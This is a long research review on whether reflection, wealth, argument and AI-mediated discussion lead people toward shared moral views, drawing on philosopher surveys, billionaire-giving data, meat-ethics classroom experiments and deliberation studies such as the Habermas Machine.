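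In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, answers to the ten most informative questions explained only 11.9% of the variation in answers to the rest. There were several strong links between answers. For example, consequentialists were more likely to say that one should push a man off a bridge to save five others. But philosophers' views do not fall into a few large camps, so agreement on one question would probably leave most of the others open.

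Philosophers also did not move toward agreement over time. Bourget and Chalmers had surveyed them in 2009, and they compared similar departments in both years. Exclusive support for deontology fell from 25.9% to 22.5% and for consequentialism from 23.6% to 21.3%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2%. Support for moral realism rose slightly, from 56.4% to 59.9%. Among the people who answered both surveys, most shifts were under two percentage points, which Bourget and Chalmers take to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But totals can hide individual changes, since a theory's support stays the same if ten people abandon it and ten others adopt it.

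The largest gap between specialists and other philosophers was in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists and 17% of others believed in God. People may take up the subject because they are already religious, so this does not show that studying the arguments leads to theism. Ethics was not among the fields with the largest gaps. Of the respondents who specialised in normative ethics, 49% thought it wrong to eat meat, compared with 45% of all respondents. An earlier study by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues found a wider gap, with 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rating meat-eating as bad.

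Philosophers are an imperfect test of whether reflection makes moral views converge. Even a long career allows much less reflection than optimists about convergence have in mind. Academics also get attention for defending new positions and gain little from agreeing with colleagues. Most respondents came from one tradition, and people with a strong interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Their judgements were not fully stable, since the share who would divert a runaway trolley toward one person to save five differed by about 12 points depending on whether they had already considered the bridge case. Some of these problems would make philosophers disagree more than ideal reasoners would, but their shared tradition probably makes them disagree less than humanity as a whole would.

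Most philosophers expect some disagreement to survive good reasoning. About 70% think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% deny it. Philosophers are almost evenly split over moral motivation, so their answers are little help in deciding whether people who learned the moral truth would act on it.

### Agreement on useful things

People everywhere value health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought warns that this may be only because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. This is easy to miss in a survey, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Supporters of the three theories of well-being in the philosophers' survey would presumably all say that malaria should be cured. A hedonist wants to cure it because it is painful, a desire theorist because its victims want to be well, and an objective-list theorist because it keeps them from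 learning and from seeing their friends.

Surveys can also overstate agreement because people may tell interviewers what they think is respectable. Similarly, as Forethought points out, most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

Surveys also cover only humans, who have similar bodies and lives. Forethought expects that with advanced technology, some people would remain as they are, others would enhance their biology, and others would become digital minds and redesign themselves in many different ways. They might also consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. Even if surveys found that every country now agreed on moral questions, that would be weak evidence about what their descendants would want.

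Questions are more informative when they separate things people value as means from things they value for their own sake. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether they would enter Robert Nozick's hypothetical machine, which would give them whatever experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, none of them real. About 77% said no and 13% said yes. Both groups presumably want to cure malaria, so a question about that would not have revealed this disagreement.

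## Wealth, self-interest and giving

Even if people never agree about ethics, greater wealth may make them willing to spend more on ethical goals. Forethought expects that the people who make the big decisions after advanced AI arrives will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most people care at least a little about others, and that may be enough to make them give once they have everything they want for themselves.

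### The abundance argument

A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, and a tenth adds hardly anything. Giving need not lose value in this way, since the thousandth life a donor saves matters as much as the first. So a person who grows richer should eventually reach a point where giving away another dollar does more for her than spending it on herself.

Suppose a person gets ln(*c*) units of satisfaction from spending *c* dollars on herself, and *k* units from each dollar she gives away, where *k* is 0.000001. An extra dollar spent on herself gives her about 1/*c* units. If she has $50,000 and spends it all on herself, the last dollar gives her about 0.00002 units, twenty times what she would get from giving it away, so she gives nothing. But 1/*c* falls as she spends more, and it equals *k* when *c* is 1/*k*, or $1 million. She gives away every dollar beyond that. If her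 fortune is *W* dollars and *W* is above $1 million, she therefore gives away a share of 1 − 1/(*kW*), which is 90% of a $10 million fortune and 99.9% of a $1 billion fortune.

If people become rich enough, it hardly matters how generous they were at the start. Someone who cares a thousandth as much about giving as about spending on herself will keep up to $1 billion. But if her $10 million grows a millionfold, to $10 trillion, she will give away 99.99% of it. This argument requires much weaker moral motivation than widespread convergence does, because nobody has to put morality first. Its weak points are its assumptions about what people want for themselves and what they give to.

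### Wants that never fill up

In the model, people eventually have all they want for themselves, but real people might always want more. In their shorter post, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people collecting galaxies like stamps, and Forethought points out that a person can coherently want two thousand happy copies of herself twice as much as one thousand.

To add such a want to the model, suppose that galaxies give their owner *s* units of satisfaction per dollar, however many she has. Once she has paid for ordinary comforts, she will spend the rest on galaxies if *s* is larger than *k*, and give it away if *k* is larger. If *s* is 10% smaller than *k*, she still gives away 99.9% of $1 billion, but if *s* is 10% larger, she gives away nothing, however rich she becomes. Real people would probably divide their money less sharply. But greater wealth favours whichever wants are slowest to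 be satisfied, whether or not they are altruistic.

Status may be the most familiar want of this kind. Someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than her rival can never be sure of having enough, because the rival can build more too. The desire for status can also encourage giving. Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* (2026) reports that Forbes, best known for ranking the rich, will now also track their gifts. A billionaire competing for a place on such a list may donate a great deal, but the competition gives her no reason to ask whether the money does any good.

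Altruistic wants can be fully met too. The model keeps *k* constant, which suits a total utilitarian who always wants more happy lives, but not someone who wants to end poverty and has less to pay for once nobody is poor. Moorhouse told a reader of the post that helping others becomes cheaper as a society gets richer, but mostly in ways that also make it cheaper for those others to help themselves. He noted that animals are an exception.

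The model's second weakness is that it counts every donated dollar as well spent, whatever the cause. Donors often choose causes because of personal experience. According to Infobae's *Quiénes son los mayores filántropos de Estados Unidos y cuánto dinero donaron* (2026), Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $477 million in 2025 to research on Parkinson's disease, which his mother had. This is a good cause, but a son who gives for that reason wants that particular good (the good de re), and he would probably not switch to a better cause if he learned of one.

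Donors also disagree about what helps. Fortune (2026) reports that younger donors tend to favour systemic issues such as climate change and racial justice, while older ones focus more on health and education. In June 2026 it also reported Elon Musk's opinion that the $26 billion MacKenzie Scott had given away "makes the world a worse place". If donors can disagree about whether a gift does good or harm, generosity alone will not bring a civilization close to the narrow target of a near-best future.

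### What billionaires give

Billionaires are the nearest thing we have to a test of the abundance argument, since they can already buy almost anything for sale. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

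Other sources roughly support these figures. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026), from a company that collects data on the wealthy, counts 3,795 billionaires with a combined $15.1 trillion in 2025. $50 billion is 6.6% of the assumed return on that wealth. Altrata's *Ultra High Net Worth Philanthropy 2024* (2024) found that people worth at least $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, almost 38% of all giving by individuals. Billionaires gave 8% of all giving by individuals, which implies about $40 billion.

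The 5% return is a cautious assumption for recent years. Billionaires' total wealth rose by 12.8% in 2025, or about $1.7 trillion, and $50 billion is 3% of that. Part of the increase came from new billionaires, so $50 billion is a somewhat larger share of existing billionaires' gains.

*Forbes* estimates how much the 400 richest Americans have given over their lifetimes. It counts only money that has reached charities, not pledges or money still in the donors' own foundations. It then divides each person's gifts by the sum of those gifts and their current wealth. The table combines the *Forbes* results reported in ThinkAdvisor (2024), a 2025 article reprinted by Graphic Online, and *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026) in Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition.

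| Year | Total wealth of the 400 | Lifetime giving | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.4 trillion | $287 billion | 5.0% |
| 2025 | $6.6 trillion | $319 billion | 4.6% |
| 2026 | about $8 trillion | $366 billion | 4.4% |

In 2023 the share was just under 6%, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Vague Pledges Notwithstanding, Top Billionaires Remain a Stingy Lot* (2023). The richest Americans gave more each year, but their wealth grew faster, so the share they had given away fell. The abundance argument implies that it should have risen. But three years is a short period, and rising stock prices can make people much richer before they decide what to do with the money.

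The $47 billion rise in the last year also suggests that Forethought's worldwide figure of $50 billion may be too low, although part of the rise could come from changes in who is on the list and from better information about old gifts. Even if the true figure were $100 billion, billionaires would be giving only about 13% of the assumed return.

The differences between individuals are a better test. Whatever the value of *k*, the model predicts that among equally generous people the richest will give away the largest share. But the 2026 figures show that George Soros, who has $8.6 billion left, has given away 74% of his fortune. Brin had given $5.1 billion by early 2026, about 2% of the $256 billion fortune that Insider.gr's *Ποιος είναι ο πλουσιότερος άνθρωπος στις ΗΠΑ για το 2026* (2026) reports for September. Of the twelve richest Americans, only Warren Buffett had given away more than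 a tenth of his fortune, according to Forbes figures in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. People with the same wealth evidently differ enormously in how much they want to give.

These comparisons are biased because giving money away makes a person poorer. Soros would be much higher on the list if he had kept his money. Still, more than 40% of the 400 have given away less than 1% of their wealth, and about 45 have given nothing or almost nothing.

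Billionaires may yet give much more. Most of their wealth is in companies, which they neither consume nor give away, and some may be saving to give more later. Americans left $62 billion to charity in bequests in 2025, about a tenth of all giving in the country (Bergdoll 2026). Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give away half of their fortunes, either during their lives or in their wills. *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge* (Lutz 2025) found that only 9 of 256 signers had given away half after fifteen years, but most of the others still have time.

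### Whether richer people are more generous

Forethought says that wealth is hardly correlated today with the share of their money that people give away, and that within rich countries, richer people may even give a smaller share. Researchers disagree about this.

*The Nature and Causes of the U-Shaped Charitable Giving Profile* (James and Sharpe, 2007) examined why American households at the bottom and top of the income scale appear to give a larger share of their income than those in the middle. The pattern at the bottom came mainly from a small group who gave at least a tenth of their income, many of them retired people with low incomes but considerable savings. The U shape is therefore weak evidence of how generous poor people are in general.

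In *Having Less, Giving More* (2010), Paul Piff and colleagues reported that people who placed themselves lower on the social scale shared more with a stranger in a laboratory game. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle found nearly the opposite in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (2015). In large representative surveys from several countries, people of higher class were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger percentage of their income. The surveys deserve more weight here because they cover many more people and ask about actual donations, though people may exaggerate what they give.

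A field experiment helps to explain why the results conflict. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) delivered envelopes to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. The envelopes visibly contained either cash or a bank card that only the intended recipient could use. Rich households returned more of them than poor ones. But once the researchers accounted for how badly poor households needed the money and for the pressures of poverty, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

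The abundance argument assumes this result, since the model's rich and poor have the same preferences and differ only in what they can afford. But giving away 99.9% of a fortune is a very different decision from returning a stranger's €20, which costs a rich household almost nothing.

Comparisons between countries are less helpful. Fortune (2026) reports that the median Canadian adult has about $148,000 in wealth and the median American $69,000. Yet Canadians gave $11.8 billion in a year and would have had to give $26.2 billion to match the share of income that Americans gave. Mean wealth is higher in the United States because it has many more billionaires. Religion, taxes and what neighbours expect may affect giving more than either median or mean wealth does.

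None of this research follows the same people as they become a thousand times richer. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's post suggested that wealth might gradually improve people's morals, because richer and happier people have more time and emotional energy to think about ethics, and because ending the worst childhood abuse would probably mean fewer cruel adults. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that ethics still competes with other uses of leisure and that the behaviour of the very rich still depends on social competition.

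### Self-interest and the general good

Perhaps a civilization could reach a near-best future without anyone giving anything away. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that we get our dinner because the butcher, the brewer and the baker want to earn a living, not because they are kind. Hardly anyone has ever worked to make the whole world rich, but it is far richer than it was a few centuries ago because people who trade and cooperate for their own benefit usually enrich each other. Forethought asks whether value in general could work the same way, so that people who pursued only their own good would produce a future that was good overall.

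It finds one set of assumptions under which this would work. They are that the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone in it, and that goodness is, as described earlier, a quality of certain experiences, which people recognise when they have them. Everyone would then come to want the same wonderful experiences for themselves, and a world of selfish people might look much like a world of people trying to do good.

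The outcome also depends on whether people's wants for themselves run out. Suppose the selfish owners of 100,000 galaxies need only 100 of them to have every pleasure they care about. If they leave the rest empty, the future achieves 0.1% of what a total utilitarian thinks it could. If instead they want more bliss without limit, and fill every galaxy with happy copies of themselves, the total utilitarian gets nearly everything she wants. Nobody can argue both that abundance will make people generous and that the same people's self-interest will fill the universe with happiness, because the first requires their wants for themselves to run out and the second requires that they don't.

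Without those assumptions, self-interest and the general good can come apart in several ways.

**Lives that nobody creates.** A happy life benefits the person who lives it, but that person can't pay anyone in advance to create her. People have children because they want them, and the number they want doesn't depend on how many happy lives the universe could support.

**Servants designed to be content.** A butcher sells meat only if the price is worth it to him, so trade generally benefits both him and his customer. But the designer of a digital servant chooses what it will want, and can make it willing to accept any terms. Its agreement therefore doesn't protect it the way the butcher's freedom to refuse does. A buyer who doesn't care about the servant will also choose the cheapest mind that does the job, even if a much happier one costs only 1% more.

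If the best experiences are possible only for minds very unlike ours, nobody has a selfish reason to produce them. People may also turn down pleasures they could have. Forethought thinks people might refuse, perhaps reasonably, to become machines for producing good experiences, even if hedonism is true. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, most philosophers turned down Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that would simulate any experience they wanted.

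Wild nature or beauty may be valuable even if no one enjoys it. On some egalitarian views, making rich people richer can make the world worse by increasing inequality.

Forethought doubts that self-interest is even the best way to produce wealth, since a population that worked for the world's total wealth as termites work for their colony might produce far more. The comparison with markets is also misleading because everyone can see that money is useful, but people may not know what is ultimately good for them.

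### Goods that serve any goal

People with very different aims will need many of the same things. Someone who wants to build shrines to herself and someone who wants to fill the universe with happy minds both need scientific knowledge and great feats of engineering. Whatever people want, they will probably also spread life and complex systems and satisfy many of their own preferences. If some of these things are valuable in themselves, the future will contain a good deal of value that nobody aimed for.

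Forethought's main objection is that people who want a good only as a means will produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake, as with the two book buyers described earlier. How much less depends on how useful the good remains. Suppose a civilization divides its resources between research and building shrines. If a 1% increase in research raises the number of shrines it can build with a given amount of material by 0.1%, it builds the most shrines by spending about 9% of its resources on research. If it has already discovered almost everything useful, and the same increase in research raises that number by only 0.01%, it does best to spend about 1%. Someone who valued knowledge for its own sake would want much more research, including mathematics that nobody would ever apply and histories of species that died out long ago.

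This gap matters less if knowledge is a satiable good. A civilization that spent 9% of a galaxy's resources on research might learn nearly everything worth knowing, and the rest might add little. The outcome could be even better if satisfying preferences is what matters, whoever holds them, because a galaxy full of contented servants would then be a success.

Forethought adds that the outcome would be even worse if the correct moral view also valued things that are useless to anyone with other goals, or condemned things that are useful to them. For example, play and beauty may be valuable without helping anyone build anything, and a large, efficient system of digital workers may be useful but full of suffering.

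In the toy model of the narrow target, a future's value is the product of five factors. Suppose three of them are useful for any goal, so a civilization scores a perfect 1 on each, but it scores only 0.1 on the other two. The future then has 1% of the maximum value (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If value were the average of the five factors instead, the same future would score 64% and count as near-best. The usefulness of knowledge and engineering is therefore a reason for optimism mainly on views that let one good make up for the lack of another, and the narrow-target premise is least plausible on those views.

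## Experiments on whether discussion and argument change moral views

Surveys can show that people's moral views have changed, but they rarely show whether thinking about ethics caused the change. Experiments can test this by giving some people an argument or a discussion and comparing them with people who got neither. The most useful experiments measure beliefs and behaviour separately, since reaching a near-best future requires people to hold the right views and act on them.

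### An hour of class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, ran what they believe was the first controlled test of whether ordinary philosophy classes change what students do outside class. All three philosophers expected a class on eating meat to change students' opinions. Cokelet and Singer also expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference in purchases.

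In four large courses at the University of California, Riverside, some discussion groups spent a week on the ethics of eating meat and the others on charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms. About a week later, 1,032 students from both kinds of group answered an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers also obtained 13,642 food receipts from 495 students who paid with campus cards.

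In a second trial, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss the same article, and showed about half of them the film. They compared receipts from 113 of these students with receipts from 226 students who had not taken the courses. The table counts only purchases of at least $4.99, because cheap snacks rarely contain meat.

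| Group | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Purchases containing meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, meat classes | 43% after | 52% → 45% |
| First trial, charity classes | 29% after | 52% → 52% |
| Second trial, with film | 35% → 51% | 51% → 37% |
| Second trial, without film | 37% → 56% | 50% → 47% |
| Second trial, students outside the courses | not asked | 52% → 53% |

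An hour of discussion changed many students' stated beliefs, and it was just as effective without the film. Their meat purchases changed less, but the drop was still surprising after such a short class. Few students gave up meat altogether. In the first trial, the researchers found only one who had clearly bought meat before the class and only vegetarian food afterwards.

The evidence on purchases has several weaknesses. Researchers could not assign students to groups completely at random, and only nine teaching assistants taught the meat classes in the first trial, so differences between assistants could explain part of the result. The first trial also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but only a third of them used it. In both groups, about 10% of those who did bought a meal without meat, but so few vouchers were used that this test could easily have missed an effect of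 a few percentage points. In the second trial, the fall among students who did not see the film could be distinguished from chance only when cheap purchases were included, and then only just. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the first result to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups.

Beliefs and purchases were only loosely connected. In the second trial, meat appeared in 35% of the larger purchases by students who thought eating it was unethical, and in 50% of those by other students. The class changed the minds of 17% of students. If their rate had dropped from 50% to 35%, the share of purchases containing meat would have fallen by about 2.6 percentage points (0.17 × 15). It actually fell by about 9. This is a rough estimate because the receipts come from few students, but it suggests that most of the drop came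 from something other than new beliefs.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Some students may already have thought that eating meat was wrong, and the class may have led them to make a definite plan, such as choosing the vegetarian option at lunch the next day. Others may have found meat less appealing. If the first explanation is right, discussion can motivate people to act on their moral beliefs as well as change those beliefs, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that people will learn the moral truth and ignore it.

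Social influence may explain some of the change too. At the end of each class in the second trial, the assistant left the room and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% to 79% between groups. One assistant said a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. After the first trial, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, though his co-authors gave argument a larger role. The second trial partly supports his co-authors, because students whose assistants ate meat cut their meat purchases about as much as students whose assistants were vegetarians.

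### Whether the change lasts and spreads

The first trial found no sign that the effect faded over several weeks. The economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues followed students at another Californian college for longer after a class on the effects of meat on health and the climate. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the first results as showing that meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases, then returned to about its old level by the end of the year. In a later analysis of more than 100,000 meals over three years, Jalil's team instead found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. The longer record deserves more weight, but students had health reasons as well as moral ones to change their diets.

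*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) also reports effects, in much smaller British samples. The researchers showed people in Edinburgh a film about either the environmental costs of meat or renewable energy, then gave them a café voucher. Of the 39 people whose vouchers counted, 73% of those who saw the film about meat chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of the others. In a second study, 102 students at another university chose a meal for a formal dinner. About 20% of those who had seen a film on the environment or animal ethics chose the plant-based meal, compared with none of the control group. Each person made only one choice, and nobody discussed the films, so these studies only weakly support the Californian results.

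Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) found a much wider gap between people's intentions and their behaviour in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, which reports three randomised experiments with a 20-minute documentary. Even when viewers' intentions changed a great deal, their eating did not.

A meta-analysis of 41 randomised studies found an average reduction of 0.07 standard deviations in the consumption of meat and animal products. For a group that chooses meat half the time, that is about 3.5 percentage points. Another 22 studies, not quite rigorous enough to include, showed an effect nearly three times as large, so weaker methods probably exaggerate how easily people change. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two expert reviewers praised the meta-analysis for its openness but were critical overall,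 partly because it did not search the literature systematically. Few of the trials in the meta-analysis involved an hour of philosophical discussion, which may work better than a leaflet or a sign in a cafeteria.

### Arguments for giving to charity

Researchers have tested whether arguments increase donations, which are easier to measure than diets. In an early experiment, Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) gave participants a story about a family rescued from slavery, a Peter Singer-style argument for giving, both, or neither. People who read the story gave more, whether or not they also read the argument. People who read only the argument gave about as much as those who read neither.

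*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May 2022) found the same advantage for stories across four experiments. In three of them, participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it they would donate. In the first meat trial, students in the charity classes read Singer's argument that people should give money to save lives instead of spending it on luxuries. Afterwards, they were less inclined to say they would avoid luxuries than students in the meat classes were. They may have resented the argument or realised for the first time how demanding it was.

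After these failures, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for charity, to anyone who could write an argument that raised donations. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, the resulting preprint by Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie and colleagues, used 90 arguments from contributors. In the first study, with 2,161 people, those who read one of five promising arguments donated about $1 more of a possible $10 than those who read an unrelated text. A second study, with 8,982 people, tested all 90 arguments to find out what made some work better.

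Arguments worked better when they mentioned children, described the specific effects of a donation, or stressed how much good a small sum could do. Answering objections or pointing out that all people matter equally helped less, though a philosopher checking whether the conclusion follows would care most about those two features. The experiment shows that arguments can change what people do, but the ones that succeeded were not necessarily the soundest.

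Other teams have also found that arguments can raise donations. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, found that a version of Singer's argument raised donations about as much as a picture of a child in need. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, ran three preregistered experiments. Both a Singer-style argument and facts about a cash-transfer programme raised donations above those of a control group, though a recipient's own story raised them most.

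One of Vieira and colleagues' experiments bears directly on the difference between wanting particular good things and wanting whatever is best. Some participants read figures showing that the programme worked extremely well, and others read that it barely worked. Both groups gave about the same amount. Someone who wanted to do as much good as possible would have given more after reading the better figures, or at least responded differently to the two sets. These donors may have been moved by the existence of evidence, without considering what it showed.

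### Whether ethicists behave better

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors did not behave better on the whole than other professors, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise. The comparisons covered many kinds of conduct, including giving to charity, donating blood and organs, voting, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with one's mother, stealing library books, and whether German professors joined the Nazi party in the 1930s.

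Ethicists behaved little better even on eating meat, which they condemn more often than other philosophers do. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* reports that only about 20% of professors in other subjects condemned it, yet ethicists, other philosophers and these professors differed much less in how often they ate it. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the comparison with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They again found that ethicists generally behaved no better, though they did report eating less meat.

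People choose to become ethicists, so these comparisons cannot show how studying ethics affected them. They might have behaved worse without it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also offer two ways to reconcile the professors' results with the students'. People may mostly behave as their peers do, so an ethicist would eat what her colleagues eat, but a class may change students' behavior by changing their idea of what their classmates do. Or professors may have already made, as students, whatever changes philosophy would cause.

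The first explanation is more worrying for convergence. It implies that people who reach accurate moral views may act on them only once enough people around them do, so a small minority could be right for a long time without changing much, even its own behavior.

### Bringing opposed groups together

The meat trials gave students readings on only one side, so they provide little evidence about whether people who disagree will agree more after hearing both. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to study something closer to this. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the issues in moderated small groups and question experts. The researchers then ask the same survey questions again.

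In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend, called America in One Room, to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. A control group answered the same questions as the participants but did not attend. In "Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?" (2021), Fishkin and his colleagues reported that Republican and Democratic participants moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and disliked each other less afterwards.

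Some shifts were very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from about 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every child a government bond at birth fell from about 62% to 21%. In both cases, the party that had favored the proposal moved toward the other party's view.

About a year later, the researchers surveyed both groups again. "Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?" (2024) found that the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they had voted, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to a lasting interest in politics. This is good evidence that the weekend had a lasting effect on behavior, but participants could have stayed interested in politics even if the parties' opinions had moved apart again.

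Most voters know little about the details of a policy, so many of these shifts may have come from learning what a proposal would cost or do. This supports the hope that better information will remove much disagreement. But people can agree about a bond for newborns and still disagree about what makes a life good, which nobody at the event had to settle. Moderators also kept the discussion polite and balanced, which a civilization's debates may not be.

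### The order of the cases

Deliberation can help only if people's judgements depend mainly on the reasons they consider. To test this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public the same moral cases, such as the runaway trolley, in different orders. The order affected the judgements of all three groups about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

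In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more thought would help. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The effect was no smaller among these participants, or among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

The share of philosophers whose answers depend on the order is fairly small, about 12 points for the trolley case in Bourget and Chalmers's survey. A few minutes' delay is also far shorter than the long reflection that optimists have in mind, and someone who returned to the same cases many times in different orders might stop being influenced by which came first. But the effect on general principles is more troubling than the effect on single cases, because people use principles to judge new cases. If a philosopher accepts a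 principle partly because of the case she happened to see first, further reasoning from that principle will carry that influence forward. Two careful people who start with the same intuitions could therefore reach very different views.

### From an hour to a century

The first hour of class probably persuades students who were already close to changing their minds, so each later hour would persuade a smaller share of those who remain. In the second meat trial, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, so the class persuaded about 27% of those who had not agreed before. If every further hour persuaded the same share of the rest, about 97% would agree after ten hours. Ethicists have spent far longer on such questions, yet only about 60% of them condemned eating meat, though they answered a differently worded question.

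The choice of topic also limits what we can learn from the trials. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that people should eat less of it, so any effect of good arguments should push students the same way. They expected that arguments on a more divisive subject might push students in different directions. The questions that matter most for a near-best future, such as how many people there should be and what their lives should be like, are more divisive.

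Experiments of this length also cannot show whether students who come to agree are moving toward the truth or toward whatever their teachers and friends believe. A better test would start with people who disagree, give them the best arguments on every side in different orders, and follow them for years to see whether they reach the same views. Discussion led by AI systems could make such a trial much cheaper. Even then, participants would be reflecting within one culture and one lifetime, so it would be hard to know whether any agreement would last in later generations.

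## AI advice and AI-mediated discussion

AI systems could give people far more careful argument than a class or a weekend of deliberation does. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason to expect much from this. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Bostrom speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human cortex is ill suited to it, so that "our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all.

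A better adviser could remove whatever moral disagreement comes from factual errors and bad reasoning, and could supply new arguments.

### Why good advice may leave people divided

Forethought doubts that AI advice will bring most people to the same view. People start from different moral views and trust different ways of reflecting, and facts alone do not determine the free parameters described earlier.

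People also tend to choose advisers who share their premises. Politicians, for example, pick advisers who broadly agree with them and ask how to carry out their programme, but rarely whether it is a mistake. Someone committed to environmentalism, a religion or the interests of biological humans could likewise ask an AI system to reflect on everything except that commitment. Two people with different commitments might each get excellent advice and end up disagreeing more, because each now pursues their original commitment more consistently.

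Many people may also not want to know what is really good. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on this confusing, assume that their own views would survive reflection, or regard their wiser selves as unpleasantly alien.

An AI adviser could try to talk people through the arguments. Forethought doubts this would often work, and compares it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. Later generations may be easier to teach, just as children today learn ideas that would have baffled the priest.

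### Statements that a group can accept

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then picked the best drafts by simulating a ranked-choice election. The participants ranked those drafts themselves, criticised the winner in private, then ranked revised versions.

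In one experiment, an extra member of each group acted as a mediator, who also wrote statements and could earn a bonus when the group preferred them. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to about one person switching sides in every five groups. Groups whose members read one another's opinions without a mediator did not become less divided.

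Agreement within groups does not guarantee agreement between them. Suppose 60% of a population supports a proposal, and people form random groups of five, each of which ends up unanimously adopting the view most of its members started with. About 68% of the groups would support the proposal and 32% would oppose it, so the population would be almost as divided as before.

Tessler and colleagues had 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, discuss the same nine questions in separate groups to see whether the groups' views shifted in the same direction. They found some evidence of a shared shift on five questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not shift. The shifts did not appear to come from a slant in the machine's statements,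 although this analysis was exploratory.

These results are encouraging about compromise but give little evidence about whether anyone's views improved. The researchers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, and it does not check facts. People may also endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In 60% of rounds in the main experiments, participants said their view had not changed.

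A mediator also has to weigh people's views against each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, explains that an earlier version could either weigh everyone's preferences equally or give priority to the most dissatisfied member. It also warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who express themselves poorly or write in non-standard English. People with minority opinions made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. But if someone had an accurate and very unusual moral view, a statement acceptable to everybody would probably leave out whatever made it unusual.

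In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak, but neither changed position on the policy they were discussing.

### Correcting factual mistakes

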